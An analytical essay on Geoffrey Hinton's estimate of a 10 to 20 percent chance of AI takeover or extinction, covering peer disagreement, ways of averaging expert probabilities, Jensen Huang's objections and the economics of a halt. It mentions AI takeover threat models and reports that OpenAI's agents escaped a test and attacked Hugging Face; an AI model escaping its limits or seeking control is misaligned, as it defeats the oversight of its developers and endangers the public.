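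Assuming a roughly constant yearly risk is plausible for asteroid strikes but suits AI takeover badly. On Hinton's argument, the danger depends on AI becoming more intelligent than people, so the risk of takeover should be low before that happens and much higher soon afterwards. It might then fall again, because 20 years of superintelligent systems harming no one would give people good reason to think the systems were safe. Christiano did not extend his three-year figure to 80 percent over 30 years, and doing so ignores this possibility.

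The opposite simplification is to assume that all the danger comes when superintelligence arrives. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone then, and none afterwards. In 2023, Hinton expected superintelligence in five to 20 years. If every year in that period was equally likely, it had a one in three chance of arriving within a decade, so the chance of extinction within a decade was 5 percent. If he now thought it certain to arrive within 10 years, that chance would triple to 15 percent, even if he thought superintelligence no more likely to kill everyone than before. The chance of extinction within 30 years would be 15 percent in both cases.

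## His own view of more than 50 percent and the adjustment toward colleagues

In June 2024, Hinton gave METR two explanations of his 10 to 20 percent estimate, and in both it was lower than the figure he would have given on his own. In one, he put the threat at "more than 50%" himself but gave the lower range to take account of "the opinions of everybody I know". In the other, he called himself "slightly depressive", and so inclined to think that "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". He said he moderated this to 10 to 20 percent because other people think we do have some clue.

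The two explanations differ slightly. Giving 50 percent because nobody has a clue follows a rule he had attributed to Pascal in the Spectator a year earlier. Ignorance alone doesn't justify going above 50 percent. Hinton may go higher because he thinks less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones. We can't tell from the METR session how much of his higher figure comes from that argument and how much from not knowing.

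### Whether he repeated it

He does not seem to have given the higher figure in public again. He came closest in June 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), where he described two positions he considered extreme. LeCun, his former postdoctoral researcher, thinks people will always be in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, is confident that it would kill everyone. The host, Steven Bartlett, asked which Hinton would bet on. Hinton said the probability was in between and that he didn't know where. He added that he often says 10 to 20 percent, "but that's just gut".

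The reason he gave Bartlett was that people still make these systems and are "pretty ingenious", so enough research might produce AI that never wants to harm us. This reason to expect a better outcome doesn't depend on his colleagues' views, so the METR account may be incomplete. Part of the gap between 50 percent and 10 to 20 percent could come from Hinton's own hopes for safety research.

When he accepted 10 percent on *Newsnight* in September 2026, he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports. Later that month he gave an interview to NDTV, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* attributes a percentage to him that NDTV's own piece lacks: a 10 to 20 percent risk of catastrophic harm, which he called a gut feeling. He mentioned neither his colleagues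 nor a higher private figure in either account. Campaigners, on the other hand, sometimes quote the higher figure alone, as in If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*

*Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), published in El País on 21 October, gives a much lower figure in its headline: "I'm not a doomer. I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Hinton could have been talking about a narrower event or a shorter period, or the translation may have distorted his words. A single headline that conflicts with what he said on *Newsnight* six weeks earlier and on *Firing Line* the next month is poor evidence that he changed his mind.

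### His own view and his view after listening to others

A builder looks at a damp ceiling and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the roof is leaking. Two other builders blame the pipes. She still finds her own reasoning just as convincing, so her independent impression, which is what she would estimate if she ignored other people's opinions, remains 60 percent. But she knows that she is sometimes wrong and that the other two are good at their jobs. Her all-things-considered estimate, which gives weight to their opinions, might be 35 percent, and she should use that one when she decides whether to pay for a new roof.

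By Hinton's account to METR, "more than 50 percent" is his independent impression and 10 to 20 percent is his all-things-considered estimate. An independent impression rests on reasons that a person has thought through himself, rather than on other people's beliefs. It need not be original, and Hinton told Bartlett that other people had recognised the danger 20 years ago and that he was slow to see it.

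He had already criticised LeCun for failing to make this kind of adjustment. When the two argued on X in late 2023, LeCun asked whether open-source software could have stopped Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, according to Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*. Hinton sarcastically suggested open-sourcing nuclear weapons too. In another post from around that time, he wrote that LeCun, by thinking the risk of a takeover was minuscule, put a great deal of weight on his own opinion and hardly any on those of many equally qualified experts.

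Hinton's complaint is fair only if LeCun meant to give an all-things-considered estimate. If LeCun was reporting where his own arguments led him, he was doing what Hinton did when he told METR "more than 50 percent." The complaint also assumes that LeCun must take account of equally qualified people who are more worried than he is. The same standard requires Hinton to take account of those who are less worried, including LeCun.

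### Why a disagreement might be a reason to change your mind

Philosophers have debated this since the early 2000s under the name "peer disagreement." A peer is someone who has the same evidence as you and is just as good at judging it. In his 2007 paper *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. You confidently work out in your head that everyone owes 43 dollars, but a friend who saw the same bill and is as good at arithmetic as you gets 45. Christensen thinks you should now be about as confident in her answer as in yours, since one of you has made a mistake and you have no more reason to think it was her.

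Adam Elga reached a similar conclusion in *Reflection and Disagreement*, published the same year. He held that you should give a peer's view the same weight as your own, and defended this with an example. Suppose that you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If you were entitled to favour your own verdict each time simply because it is yours, you could conclude that you had been right more often than your friend, and so were the better judge, without ever checking a photograph of the finish.

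Thomas Kelly disagrees. He thinks the original evidence still matters after the two people discover that they disagree. If one judged it correctly and the other misread it, a rule that moves both to the midpoint treats good and bad reasoning alike, and the first person has to give up a conclusion that the evidence supports. Kelly thinks each should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a capable person read it differently, and that the one who reasoned well may have to move less.

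The usual reply is that each person feels like the one who reasoned well. This reply is strong in the restaurant case, where both people did the same sum, but weaker when one of them can see a specific mistake. If your friend says that everyone owes 450 dollars, which is more than the whole bill, you don't have to meet her halfway, and Christensen agrees. Hinton's dispute with LeCun is harder than either case because they can't check the answer afterwards, as the diners can with a calculator.

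Hinton's adjustment is much closer to Elga and Christensen's views than to Kelly's, but his earlier career was closer to Kelly's. He told Bartlett that he had pushed neural networks for about 50 years "because so few people believed in it". If someone had asked him in the 1970s for the probability that neural networks would work, taking into account the views of everybody he knew, the honest answer might have been very low, and he would still have been right to carry on. A field benefits from having a few people work on ideas that most of their colleagues reject, as long as somebody can bear the consequences if they are wrong. But for governments deciding how much to spend on AI safety, the adjusted number is usually better.

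### Whether his colleagues fit the argument

The case for adjusting requires that his colleagues are about as well informed as he is, that they do not all make the same mistakes, and that he knows what they think.

Some of Hinton's colleagues plainly know as much about neural networks as he does. Bengio and LeCun shared his Turing Award. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, recommends giving the three men's opinions on AI risk more weight than most other sources, but giving any single expert less weight here than on most other subjects. Knowing how to train a network answers only part of the question, because the risk also depends on what goals very capable systems will have and on how companies and governments behave. Hinton therefore has no obvious advantage over his colleagues, as the argument for adjusting toward them requires. But the same reasoning makes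 many more people's opinions relevant, so it is unclear why he should average only over his acquaintances in computing.

Hinton leaves some people out of this adjustment. He told NDTV that those who see no chance of harm, like Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, have "a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down. This is a legitimate reason to discount someone's view because it doesn't assume the view is wrong. But if Hinton applied it to everyone, he would have to exclude many of his colleagues. LeCun worked for Meta when they argued, and Hinton himself was at Google until the spring of 2023. The heads of AI companies who warn about extinction also have money at stake, though it is harder to say which way it pushes them.

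Hinton could also leave LeCun out by pointing to their other disagreements. LeCun has long maintained that language models understand little about the world, and Hinton thinks they do understand. On Elga's account, when two people differ on a whole cluster of related questions, each may reasonably doubt that the other is a peer on any one of them. But that would excuse both men from moving towards each other's estimates, so Hinton can't use it and still accuse LeCun of ignoring equally qualified experts.

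The independence of their errors is more doubtful. Averaging helps because one person's mistake tends to cancel another's, and it stops helping when they make the same mistake. If every pair of experts' errors has a correlation of *ρ* (0 when the errors are unrelated, 1 when they are identical), then the average of *n* experts is only as good as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

experts whose errors are unrelated. With a correlation of one half, 100 experts are worth about two.

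Nobody has measured how correlated the views of Hinton's acquaintances are, but there are reasons to think the correlation is substantial. He told Bartlett that few good universities had groups working on neural networks, so the best young students who believed in them came to him. Many of the people he knows therefore chose the field because they shared his view of it, then learned it from him or from one another. This probably makes them more likely to expect AI to become very powerful. It might also make them reluctant to believe that their life's work will end badly. These effects push their estimates in opposite directions, and averaging the estimates removes neither effect.

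He probably knows some of his colleagues' estimates and guesses at the rest. Bengio publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 percent in 2023. LeCun has put the risk from AI below that of an asteroid wiping people out, usually reported as less than 0.01 percent. But LeCun's view was open to dispute. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a 2023 online post about one of his arguments, asked whether he had ever said there was no threat. The commenter thought LeCun saw several ways the problem could be manageable and believed people could reconsider if things began to look bleak. Someone with that view could give a very low estimate now and a higher one later.

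Most researchers have never published an estimate. Hendrycks designed the May 2023 statement partly for researchers who worried in private, which suggests that researchers understated their concern to one another in those years. If Hinton's impression of what "everybody I know" thinks comes from ordinary conversation with them, the estimate he attributes to them may be too low for the same reason.

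Hinton's remark about being slightly depressive is a separate reason to lower his estimate, one that doesn't depend on what his colleagues think. Bengio agreed with this self-assessment when he talked to the Associated Press in May 2023. In TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*, he says the main difference between them is that Hinton is "kind of a pessimistic person", while he himself is more optimistic. Even so, Bengio's estimate of 20 percent is at the top of Hinton's public range. If Hinton's temperament were the only thing to correct for, Bengio's figure would be a natural place to stop, and any further reduction would have to come from the views of people like LeCun.

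### How much weight he would be giving himself

Hinton has never described a calculation, and he very likely didn't do one. We can still ask what his answer implies. As an illustration, suppose that his own view is exactly 50 percent and that his colleagues' is 5 percent, which was also the median answer in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Call the weight he puts on himself *w*. To reach 15 percent, the middle of his range, by a plain average, he needs

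$$50w + 5(1 - w) = 15, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \tfrac{10}{45} \approx 0.22.$$

He would be giving 22 percent of the weight to his own opinion and 78 percent to theirs.

Many forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities themselves, which may work better when the probabilities are small. Lowering one estimate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent makes the event a hundred times less likely, which hardly changes a plain average but substantially lowers an average of log odds. In odds, 50 percent is 1 to 1 and 5 percent is 1 to 19. The natural logarithm of the odds is 0 for 50 percent, about −2.94 for 5 percent and about −1.73 for 15 percent. To get 15 percent, the colleagues' view must therefore have 1.73 divided by 2.94, or 59 percent, of the weight, and Hinton's own view 41 percent.

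| Public figure | Weight on himself, plain average | Weight on himself, average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 11% | 25% |
| 15 percent | 22% | 41% |
| 20 percent | 33% | 53% |

The weights in the second column would make sense if Hinton counted himself as an equal member of a small group, since 11 percent is an equal share among nine people and 33 percent an equal share among three. But "everybody I know" must include at least dozens of researchers. If he gave himself the same weight as each of 50 colleagues who all said 5 percent, the average would be just under 6 percent. So either he gives his own view far more weight than each colleague's, or his colleagues' estimates are well above 5 percent. If their estimates are that high and he weights everyone equally, his own opinion barely affects the result, and the 10 to 20 percent mainly reflects what his acquaintances think.

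The choice of method matters even more with the two extremes that he described to Bartlett. If LeCun's 0.01 percent and Yudkowsky's 95 percent get equal weight, the plain average is about 47.5 percent, while averaging the log-odds gives about 4 percent. Both results are "in between", and Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent lies between them.

Hinton's complaint about LeCun also depends on the averaging method. Under a plain average, anyone who gives even a tenth of the weight to experts who say 10 percent must end up at 1 percent or more, so LeCun's figure would mean that he gives them almost no weight. If he averaged log-odds instead, he could give them much more. Someone who privately puts the chance at one in a billion, and gives half the weight to experts at 10 percent, arrives at about 0.001 percent. LeCun may not have reasoned this way, but a tiny estimate doesn't prove that he ignored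 everyone else.

### Counting the same opinions twice

An all-things-considered estimate is good for making decisions but bad for combining with other people's estimates. Suppose three experts have independent impressions of 50, 5 and 5 percent, which average 20. If the first expert announces that average as his own estimate and the other two announce 5, a reader who averages the public numbers to learn what experts think will get 10 percent instead of 20.

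The reader has counted the two cautious experts twice, once directly and once inside the first expert's 20, so the first expert's real opinion gets a ninth of the weight when it should get a third. A newspaper invites the same error whenever it lists Hinton's range beside the p(doom) estimates of colleagues whose views he has already taken into account.

If all three experts adjusted, each would announce 20 percent. The average would be correct, but the list would look like a consensus among people who disagree by a factor of ten, and readers would come away too confident in that number. The adjusted numbers can also feed back into one another. If some of Hinton's colleagues raised their estimates because he left Google to warn people, and he then raises his because they seem more worried, he is partly responding to his own opinion.

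The remedy is to give both numbers and say which is which, as Hinton did in the METR session.

### Lowering the number to be believed

A less flattering explanation is that Hinton may give a lower number because a higher one would sound absurd. He told METR that he doesn't say "more than 50 percent" because others think the risk is less, which could mean that he defers to their judgement or that he expects ridicule. He called the range a "plausible thing", which could mean that it is likely to be right or that people will accept it. He could also have a motive for choosing a lower number, because he told Bartlett that his main mission now is "to warn people how dangerous AI could be", and people can easily dismiss a warning that gives humanity worse than even odds as the view of a crank.

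Several things count against the reading that Hinton was hiding his real opinion to protect his credibility. He gave the Spectator a figure of 50 percent in May 2023, in the week when more journalists were listening to him than ever before. He also told METR the higher figure on camera, and METR published the video. He had insisted months earlier that LeCun should give weight to equally qualified experts, so he didn't invent the principle to excuse his own number.

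His later record could help decide between the two explanations. If he works from his colleagues' opinions, his public figure should have risen as they became more worried. By September 2026, researchers at Anthropic were saying in public that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10 percent, and the heads of the leading AI companies had backed calls to slow down. Hinton was still saying 10 to 20. That fits a number chosen for its effect somewhat better than one he keeps recalculating, but he may also have made a rough adjustment once and repeated the result ever since. His estimate of the risk may even have risen, since he was applying the same figure to a shorter period. In any case, he could sincerely believe that he should defer to his colleagues and also be glad that the result is easier to say on the radio.

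## A gut feeling used as a warning

In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Hinton called his 10 to 20 percent estimate a wild guess and a gut feeling, but he kept using it to convince people that AI could destroy them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train many of the leading AI models, thinks a number with no research behind it does harm. Hinton agrees that his number has no research behind it, but the two disagree about what to say in public when a danger might be enormous and nobody can measure it.

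### How he describes the estimate

When Hinton gave CBS the figure in April 2025, he first said he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk", as TechSpot reports, and then called the figure a wild guess. Two months later he told Steven Bartlett that it was "just gut". The blurb for that podcast episode, The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), says the episode explains why there is "a real 20% chance" of human extinction, but omits the bottom of the range and the word "gut".

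Hinton explained the disclaimer in August 2026, when he told CNN that there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*). That autumn he told Die Zeit and Der Standard that a figure such as 11.73 percent would have no statistical meaning. He has no records of past cases to justify that precision.

Hinton uses "wild guess" and "gut feeling" interchangeably, but they are not quite the same. A doctor who suspects appendicitis before seeing any test results has a gut feeling, and it may be worth a lot because she has seen hundreds of patients with stomach pain. Someone guessing the number of beans in a sealed box is making a wild guess. Hinton's explanation to CNN fits a wild guess better, since no one has ever seen a case of AI causing human extinction.

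The range is also surprisingly narrow for a wild guess. If Hinton meant it to cover everything he thinks possible, it should include his own view, which is more than 50 percent. It makes more sense as a rough indication that the risk is well above negligible and well below an even chance.

Hinton more or less confirmed this in Vienna on 23 October 2026. He told journalists that some people deny the danger and put the chance of extinction at zero, prophets of doom put it at 99 percent, and "reasonable people like me" think it is significant. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he meant the number to show that the possibility is serious, and also that "we will probably be fine if we do the right thing". That second point is why he objects to being called a doomer.

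In an interview with the Austrian newspaper Die Presse, Hinton gave only the chance of survival. Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* relays his estimate from that interview as an 80 to 90 percent chance that humanity survives. This is equivalent to a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, but people respond very differently to the two versions. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of the students told that the cautious programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent of those told that 400 would die under it. Hinton usually gives the chance of extinction, which is the natural choice for somebody trying to warn people.

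His Vienna explanation, that people will probably be fine *provided* they do the right thing, also makes it unclear what the number assumes. The 10 to 20 percent may be the risk that remains if they do the right thing, in which case the overall risk is higher, or it could already include the chance that they don't. On the first reading, if there is a 70 percent chance that governments and companies act well, and the risk is 10 percent if they do and 50 percent if they don't, the overall risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50, or 22 percent. None of his interviews settles which reading is right, and he may never have considered the question.

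### Huang's objections

Huang had been arguing against warnings like these for months. In July 2026 he told Axios (2026) that it was "complete nonsense" to say AI would be the end of humanity, and that overreaction could slow AI adoption and weaken the United States against its competitors. In August he said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. On 18 September he told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Dina (2026) contrasts these last two remarks in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

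Huang was answering Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic, and Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade. Hinton has usually spoken of a longer period or given none, so Huang's zero and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent are closer than they look. If Hinton's estimate is spread evenly over 30 years, the risk between that interview and the end of 2030 is about 1.5 to 3 percent. At the 10 percent in a decade that Hinton accepted on *Newsnight*, it is a little over 4 percent. Huang would reject those numbers too, but the two would differ by only a few percentage points.

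On an episode of Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast released on 23 September, Klein asked Huang about Hinton's estimate, apparently describing it as the chance that AI destroys society, a looser description than either extinction or takeover. Huang replied that the number was "not grounded on research" and added, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

He is right about this. Physicists and computer scientists earn their authority by doing things that other people can check, and Hinton did nothing of that kind to get his number. Readers who trust it as much as a measurement because he has a Nobel Prize are making a mistake. But Huang's zero has no research behind it either, and it is the bolder claim. In probability theory, updating on evidence means multiplying the odds by the strength of the evidence, so a person who starts at exactly zero must stay there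 no matter what the evidence is. Huang presumably means that the chance is too small to bother with, which is a sensible belief but also a gut feeling.

He also told Klein that doomsayers had a "horrible" track record, citing Hinton's failed forecast that hospitals would not need new radiologists. That forecast was unqualified, so events could prove it wrong. A 10 percent chance of disaster is harder to refute, because it also means a 90 percent chance of no disaster, and humanity's survival to 2056 would not show the estimate was wrong.

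Huang also complains that the warnings do damage. Scribner reports his fear that young people will not go to college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for, and Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, adds that he thinks alarm is reducing local support for the industry. Both harms may be real. However, a student who gives up on college for that reason is worried about unemployment, which Hinton forecasts separately from extinction. Talk of extinction might have a similar effect on some students, though Huang offered no evidence of it. If the warnings do cause harm, that is a reason to word them carefully, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

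### Hinton's reply

Hinton answered in the Guardian on 13 October. According to Constantin, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said people told that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing "wouldn't get on the bus". He added that until recently most people had thought rogue agents communicating with one another belonged in science fiction, "and it's all happened". That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack is good evidence that AI systems can get past the limits their developers set. It is much weaker evidence about how often such a failure would end in extinction, so it doesn't justify raising an estimate from 5 percent to 15.

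Hinton denies that he is predicting, which is a little odd because a probability is a kind of prediction. He probably means that he isn't saying extinction will happen. That answers Huang's complaint about wrong predictions, but it also means Hinton can't point to any event that would show he was wrong.

Geo News reports that Hinton told CNN nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before, so Huang had no basis for his confidence. This is a strong argument against putting the risk at zero, but it is equally strong against being confident in 10 to 20 percent. Hinton seems to accept that, since his own estimates are wild guesses.

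Hinton's remaining point was that Huang has chips to sell. Demand for them has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth 5.3 trillion dollars, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. When CBS asked Huang why Americans should trust him, he said that Nvidia's success depended on customers using AI safely. That is true of ordinary accidents, which would lose Nvidia customers and bring lawsuits, but it is less reassuring about a disaster that happens once, after years of strong sales. Huang's motive only explains why he might be too optimistic, and finding out whether he is wrong requires looking at the danger itself.

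### Why nobody can check the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, had made a more careful case against numbers like Hinton's in 2024. The argument in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies to all such estimates, including very low ones. They conclude that none of the usual ways to arrive at a probability works for extinction by AI.

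Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, but nobody agrees on what is similar to building a machine more intelligent than people. Someone could conclude that the risk is tiny by counting new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or that it is huge by counting the large animals that died out after humans arrived. Hinton prefers comparisons of the second sort, between beings of unequal intelligence, such as a mother and her baby. The estimate depends on which cases a person chooses, and they have only intuition to guide that choice.

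Another way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next century, although nobody alive has seen one do it, because they know how asteroids move and how many there are. Hinton's argument about subgoals describes a way that AI systems might come to seek control, but a probability cannot be calculated from it without knowing how often they would do so and how often they would succeed.

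That leaves personal judgement. We can trust a weather forecaster's judgement because she makes a forecast every day, and we can check whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gave 30 percent. No one can do this for human extinction. Imagine that one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, and that the period passes safely. The first person gave this outcome a 90 percent chance and the second gave it 99 percent, so it favours the second by a ratio of

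$$\frac{0.99}{0.90} = 1.1,$$

which is almost no evidence at all. We would need about 32 separate worlds to come through safely before the evidence favoured the second forecaster by 20 to one. If the disaster did happen, it would favour the first forecaster by ten to one, but nobody would be there to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They think a number makes speculation look like knowledge, and that officials who would ask hard questions about an argument may accept a percentage without asking any. Newspaper coverage of Hinton's range supports this worry, because headlines often leave out the disclaimers he usually gives in the interview.

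The obvious reply is that whatever governments do about AI amounts to a bet. A finance minister who refuses to spend anything on preventing AI disasters is acting as if the risk were negligible, or as if the money would make no difference. She is behaving as though she had a probability in mind even if she declines to write it down, and writing it down lets other people argue with it. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that there are other ways to decide, such as the one they recommend, which is to choose policies that would be worth having whether the risk is high or low.

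A more modest defence is that a rough number can rule out extremes. Hinton did this in Vienna when he put deniers at one end and prophets of doom at the other, with a lot of room between them. Both zero and 99 percent require near-certainty, which nobody can justify if nobody has the evidence to calculate the risk. The argument gets weaker as the number being ruled out gets less extreme. Hinton told the BBC that even 1 percent would be very foolish, but ignorance alone can't establish that. Most of the disasters people have imagined had a chance well below 1 percent, and we can say so without a detailed theory of each. To rule out 1 percent, Hinton needs his argument that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, and the number adds little to that argument.

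### Whether anyone would get on the bus

The bus makes Hinton's estimate easy to feel. Spelled out in full, the argument would go like this:

1. Carrying on with AI as we are has about a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity.
2. Nobody would get on a bus that had a 10 percent chance of crashing.
3. Carrying on with AI is like getting on the bus.
4. So we should not carry on as we are.

In the remark that the Guardian printed, Hinton was explaining why 10 percent counts as a serious risk. The second line is enough for that, and he did not go as far as the conclusion. But he does now hold something close to the fourth line. In 2023 he had called a pause "utterly unrealistic". By September 2026 NDTV was quoting him as saying that AI had reached the point where development should slow down, and that building superintelligence without first knowing how to control it would be "very foolish".

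The second line is true, and it would still be true with a much smaller number. Nobody would take a bus with a 1 percent chance of crashing. Even one chance in a thousand would be intolerable on the way to work, because someone who rode that bus twice a day for 230 days would have a 37 percent chance of being in a crash by the end of the year. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on Hinton's 10 percent, which helps his argument if the number is unreliable. But it also means we can't use the bus to decide whether 10 percent is too much for AI. We refuse the bus at any of these levels of risk because we lose so little by waiting ten minutes for the next one.

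People do accept large risks when they have a lot to gain or when refusing is also dangerous. NASA lost two of its 135 space shuttle flights, about 1.5 percent, and astronauts kept volunteering. A patient whose heart is failing may reasonably choose an operation that kills one patient in ten. But the comparison with AI supports Hinton's warning, because astronauts and patients choose for themselves, while a handful of companies are choosing for eight billion people without asking most of them.

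Another problem with the third line is that people can't stay off this bus. If one company stops, its competitors carry on, and if the United States stops, China may continue. Even people who refuse to build the technology are exposed to what others build. Dina reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter saying that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang rejected this, saying that no one was pushing companies to ship untested products. He is right that no one forces them, but a company that waits can lose its customers and best researchers to one that doesn't.

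A closer comparison might be a bus that everybody is already riding, with several drivers fighting over the wheel. The passengers can't get off, but they could insist that the drivers slow down together. By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were asking for roughly this kind of coordinated slowdown. It is much harder than declining to board, and the comparison makes it sound easy.

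### What people would give up by refusing

Hinton thinks the benefits could be enormous. In Vienna he described a future in which people handle the risks, share the wealth that AI creates, and enjoy an age of abundance. Giving up that future would be a loss, and some economists have tried to weigh that loss against the danger.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, does this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Suppose that AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and that each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained so far. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year, which Jones puts at about six in a rich country today. One more year of AI adds 10 percent to consumption, and costs a 1 percent chance of losing a life worth *v* times consumption.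 People should therefore stop when

$$0.01 \times v = 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad v = 10.$$

As people get richer, *v* rises, because each extra pound matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How soon it reaches ten depends on the assumed rate at which extra money loses its appeal. If doubling a person's consumption makes the next pound worth half as much to them, *v* reaches ten after 40 years, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. If doubling makes the next pound worth a quarter as much, people should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about one in 25.

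We can use the same assumptions for a single gamble, which is closer to the bus example. AI either kills everyone at once or makes people permanently richer. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the gamble would be worth taking, counting only people alive today and assuming everyone shares in the gains.

| Value of the next pound after consumption doubles | Highest acceptable risk, if survivors are ten times richer | Highest acceptable risk, if survivors have unlimited wealth |
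|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 28% | Anything short of certainty |
| A quarter as much | 13% | 14% |
| An eighth as much | 8% | 8% |

The cutoff in the table's middle row falls within Hinton's range. A person with those preferences should take the gamble at 10 percent and refuse it at 20 percent. At 1 percent, everyone in the table should accept. So the bus example, unlike this calculation, leads to the same answer at 1 percent as at 10.

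If AI cured most diseases as well as making people richer, Jones finds that people would accept considerably more risk, because they would be weighing years of life against years of life. For example, someone with 40 years left who cared only about how long they lived would gain on average from a gamble that could give them 80, as long as the chance of death was below 50 percent. Most people also care about other things, such as whether their grandchildren have a world to live in. Anyone who values the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept far less risk than the table suggests.

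### More safety work or a halt

Hinton's estimate supports his demands for much more effort on making AI safe and for companies to slow down and not build superintelligence until they know how to control it. The first demand hardly depends on whether his number is right.

American regulators value preventing one death at roughly 10 million dollars. By that standard, spending 1,000 dollars per person on AI safety is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by one in 10,000. The spending would have to remove a thousandth of the extinction risk if that risk is 10 percent, or a hundredth if it is 1 percent. If the risk is 0.01 percent, the spending would have to remove all of it, and LeCun's estimate is lower still. Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research removes, and this is as hard to estimate as Hinton's number. But the required reduction is small for any risk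 above about 1 percent, so someone who thinks Hinton's estimate is ten times too high should still want most of the safety work he wants.

*The economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026), also concludes, using a fuller economic model, that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety, far more than the world makes now. People in the model prefer not to build the most capable AI at all, but only in some scenarios.

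Huang's position is further evidence that the case for safety work doesn't depend on Hinton's estimate. He says the risk of the world ending by 2030 is zero, yet he told Klein that he supported outside safety auditors. He said Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking its designs and 20 percent into making them, while most AI companies put 80 percent into making their models more capable. He expects the AI companies' split to reverse, and thinks the computing power used to evaluate models could grow tenfold. Hinton has asked companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. A company that followed Huang's advice would do a good part of what Hinton wants, though checking a product isn't the same as working out how to control something more intelligent than its makers.

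A halt is different, because everyone would lose the benefits of AI while it lasted. Suppose people have 40 years to live, have the preferences in the middle row of the table, and expect AI to make them ten times richer if it doesn't kill them. They could have it now or wait ten years while researchers make it safer. If the risk now is 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 9 percent. If the risk is 5 percent, waiting has to bring it down to about 2.3 percent. If the risk is below about 3.3 percent, waiting isn't worthwhile even if it would remove the danger completely. The difference between Hinton's 10 percent and somebody else's 1 percent hardly mattered for safety spending, but it decides whether a halt is worthwhile.

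People who care about future generations would wait in all of these cases, because ten years of lost prosperity is small compared with the loss of everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. For them, the number matters less than whether a halt would work. If only careful companies observed the halt, the least careful ones might take the lead, and the risk could rise during the wait.

People can also argue for stopping without estimating the probability of extinction. Huang told Klein that if AI companies say they can't contain their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". Hinton wants regulators to treat AI as they treat new medicines, which companies can't sell until they have shown them to be safe. Both rules depend on what a company can demonstrate about a particular system, which inspectors can at least try to check. Hinton and Huang would probably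 still disagree about when a company had failed the test, since Huang regards the escape of OpenAI's agents as a solvable engineering problem and Hinton regards it as a stark warning.

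## Whether his expertise makes the estimate reliable

Hinton can't show how he arrived at 10 to 20 percent, so people who trust the number are mostly trusting him. Their reasoning, which few of them spell out, goes roughly like this:

1. Hinton understands neural networks better than almost anyone.
2. People who understand a technology that well can foresee what it will do to society.
3. So Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity deserves special weight.

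Hinton does not argue that his expertise makes the estimate reliable, and he calls the number a gut feeling. But many listeners will assume that he is being modest and that his guess is better than anyone else's.

### What he won the Nobel Prize for

Hinton understands neural networks better than almost anyone. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave him and John Hopfield the physics prize "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hopfield had invented a network that can store and reconstruct images. Hinton built on it to create the Boltzmann machine, which can find patterns in unlabelled data (Neuroscience News, *Pioneers in Neural Networks Win 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

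The units of a Boltzmann machine switch on and off at random. Each combination of ons and offs, *s*, has an energy *E*(*s*) that depends on the weights, and combinations with low energy turn up more often:

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)/T}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-E(s')/T}}$$

Here *T* controls how random the network is, and the sum is over every possible combination. Physicists had used the same formula for gases since the nineteenth century, which is why a computing invention counted as physics. Engineers train the machine by adjusting its weights until it produces patterns about as often as they occur in the examples.

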